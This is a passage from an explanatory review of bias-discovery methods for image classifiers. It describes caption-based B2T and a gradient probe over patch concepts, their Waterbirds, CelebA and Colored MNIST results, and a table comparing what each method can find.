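B2T needs class labels but no attribute labels. Kim and colleagues used the keywords to label the groups automatically and trained with Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4 per cent for blond hair and 90.7 per cent on Waterbirds, about the same as with the true group labels (90.0 and 89.9 per cent). But B2T can only find what a caption mentions. Kim and colleagues warn that captions may be uninformative for medical and satellite images. A caption is also unlikely to mention a lemon's distance from the camera, which a decoded traversal showed clearly.

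### A gradient probe on concepts

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search the classifier's internal features instead of captions. They cut small patches from the images that the classifier assigns to a class and break the patches' features down into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts. One concept may respond to feathers and another to waves.

They then take each misclassified image and change its internal features in the direction that reduces the classifier's error. If the classifier missed a waterbird on land, this step may add the wave concept. If it mistook a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step may remove it. A concept's bias score is

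S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP).

E_FN is the share of missed images in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches the concept off. For images wrongly assigned to the class, E_FP is the share switched off minus the share switched on. If E_FN were 0.70 and E_FP were 0.60 for the wave concept, its score would be 0.65, above the 0.55 threshold at which Vitry and colleagues suspect a bias.

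The reasoning is that a missed waterbird still looks like a waterbird, so the image must have lacked some other feature that the classifier relies on. This will not always hold. For example, an unusual pose can hide a bird's beak, and a valid feature like the beak could then receive a high score.

On Waterbirds, the probe found vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. Removing the suspected concepts from the internal features, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9 to 63.8 per cent, while removing random concepts lowered it to 43.7. For blond hair in CelebA, removing the suspected concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4 to 53.8 per cent. Those concepts involved hair length, lips and eye make-up, and none correlated strongly with gender. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over too much of the face to fit into one patch.

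On Colored MNIST, the probe identified the colours of most digits, but removing them did not help. Worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2 to 23.0 per cent when the images used for the search had the same bias as the training data. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape are entangled in the concepts.

They also report that the probe does not find false biases in classifiers trained on unbiased digits. No concept scored above 0.7 for these classifiers, but at the threshold of 0.55 the probe still flagged between one and two concepts on average. These concepts barely correlated with colour, so someone who didn't know the data would have had false leads to check.

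The probe needs class labels and enough mistakes. The images must also contain the bias attribute, though it need not correlate with the class.

### Which biases each method can find

| Method | Biases it can find | Labels or answers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups | Only an attribute that someone already suspects | Class and attribute labels |
| CFKD | Attributes that the decoder can draw and the classifier responds to | Class labels and a judgement of each edit |
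| B2T | Attributes that captions of misclassified images mention | Class labels |
| Gradient probe | Local patterns that fit into a patch | Class labels |

B2T and the probe both start from the classifier's mistakes, so they find little if the available images contain almost no conflicting examples. Decoded perturbations can start from images that the classifier gets right, which is an advantage in strongly biased data. But B2T and the probe point to real photographs, so a viewer doesn't have to wonder whether a decoder added the suspicious feature.

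Neither paper compares its method with decoded perturbations on the same data. Kim and colleagues mention Li and Xu's traversals but object only that a person has to interpret them. Their experiments compare B2T with other ways of finding groups of mistakes. Vitry and colleagues compare their results with published figures for methods that use attribute labels. Delzer and Bender come closest, applying both decoded edits and clustered heatmaps to the same biased classifiers. When the other methods used SpRAy's labels, CFKD had a higher average group accuracy than all of them on four of the five datasets they could test, but a lower one than all of them on asymmetric Camelyon17. Delzer and Bender measured how well each method repaired the classifier, not whether a person could use the pictures or the clusters to name a bias they did not already know.
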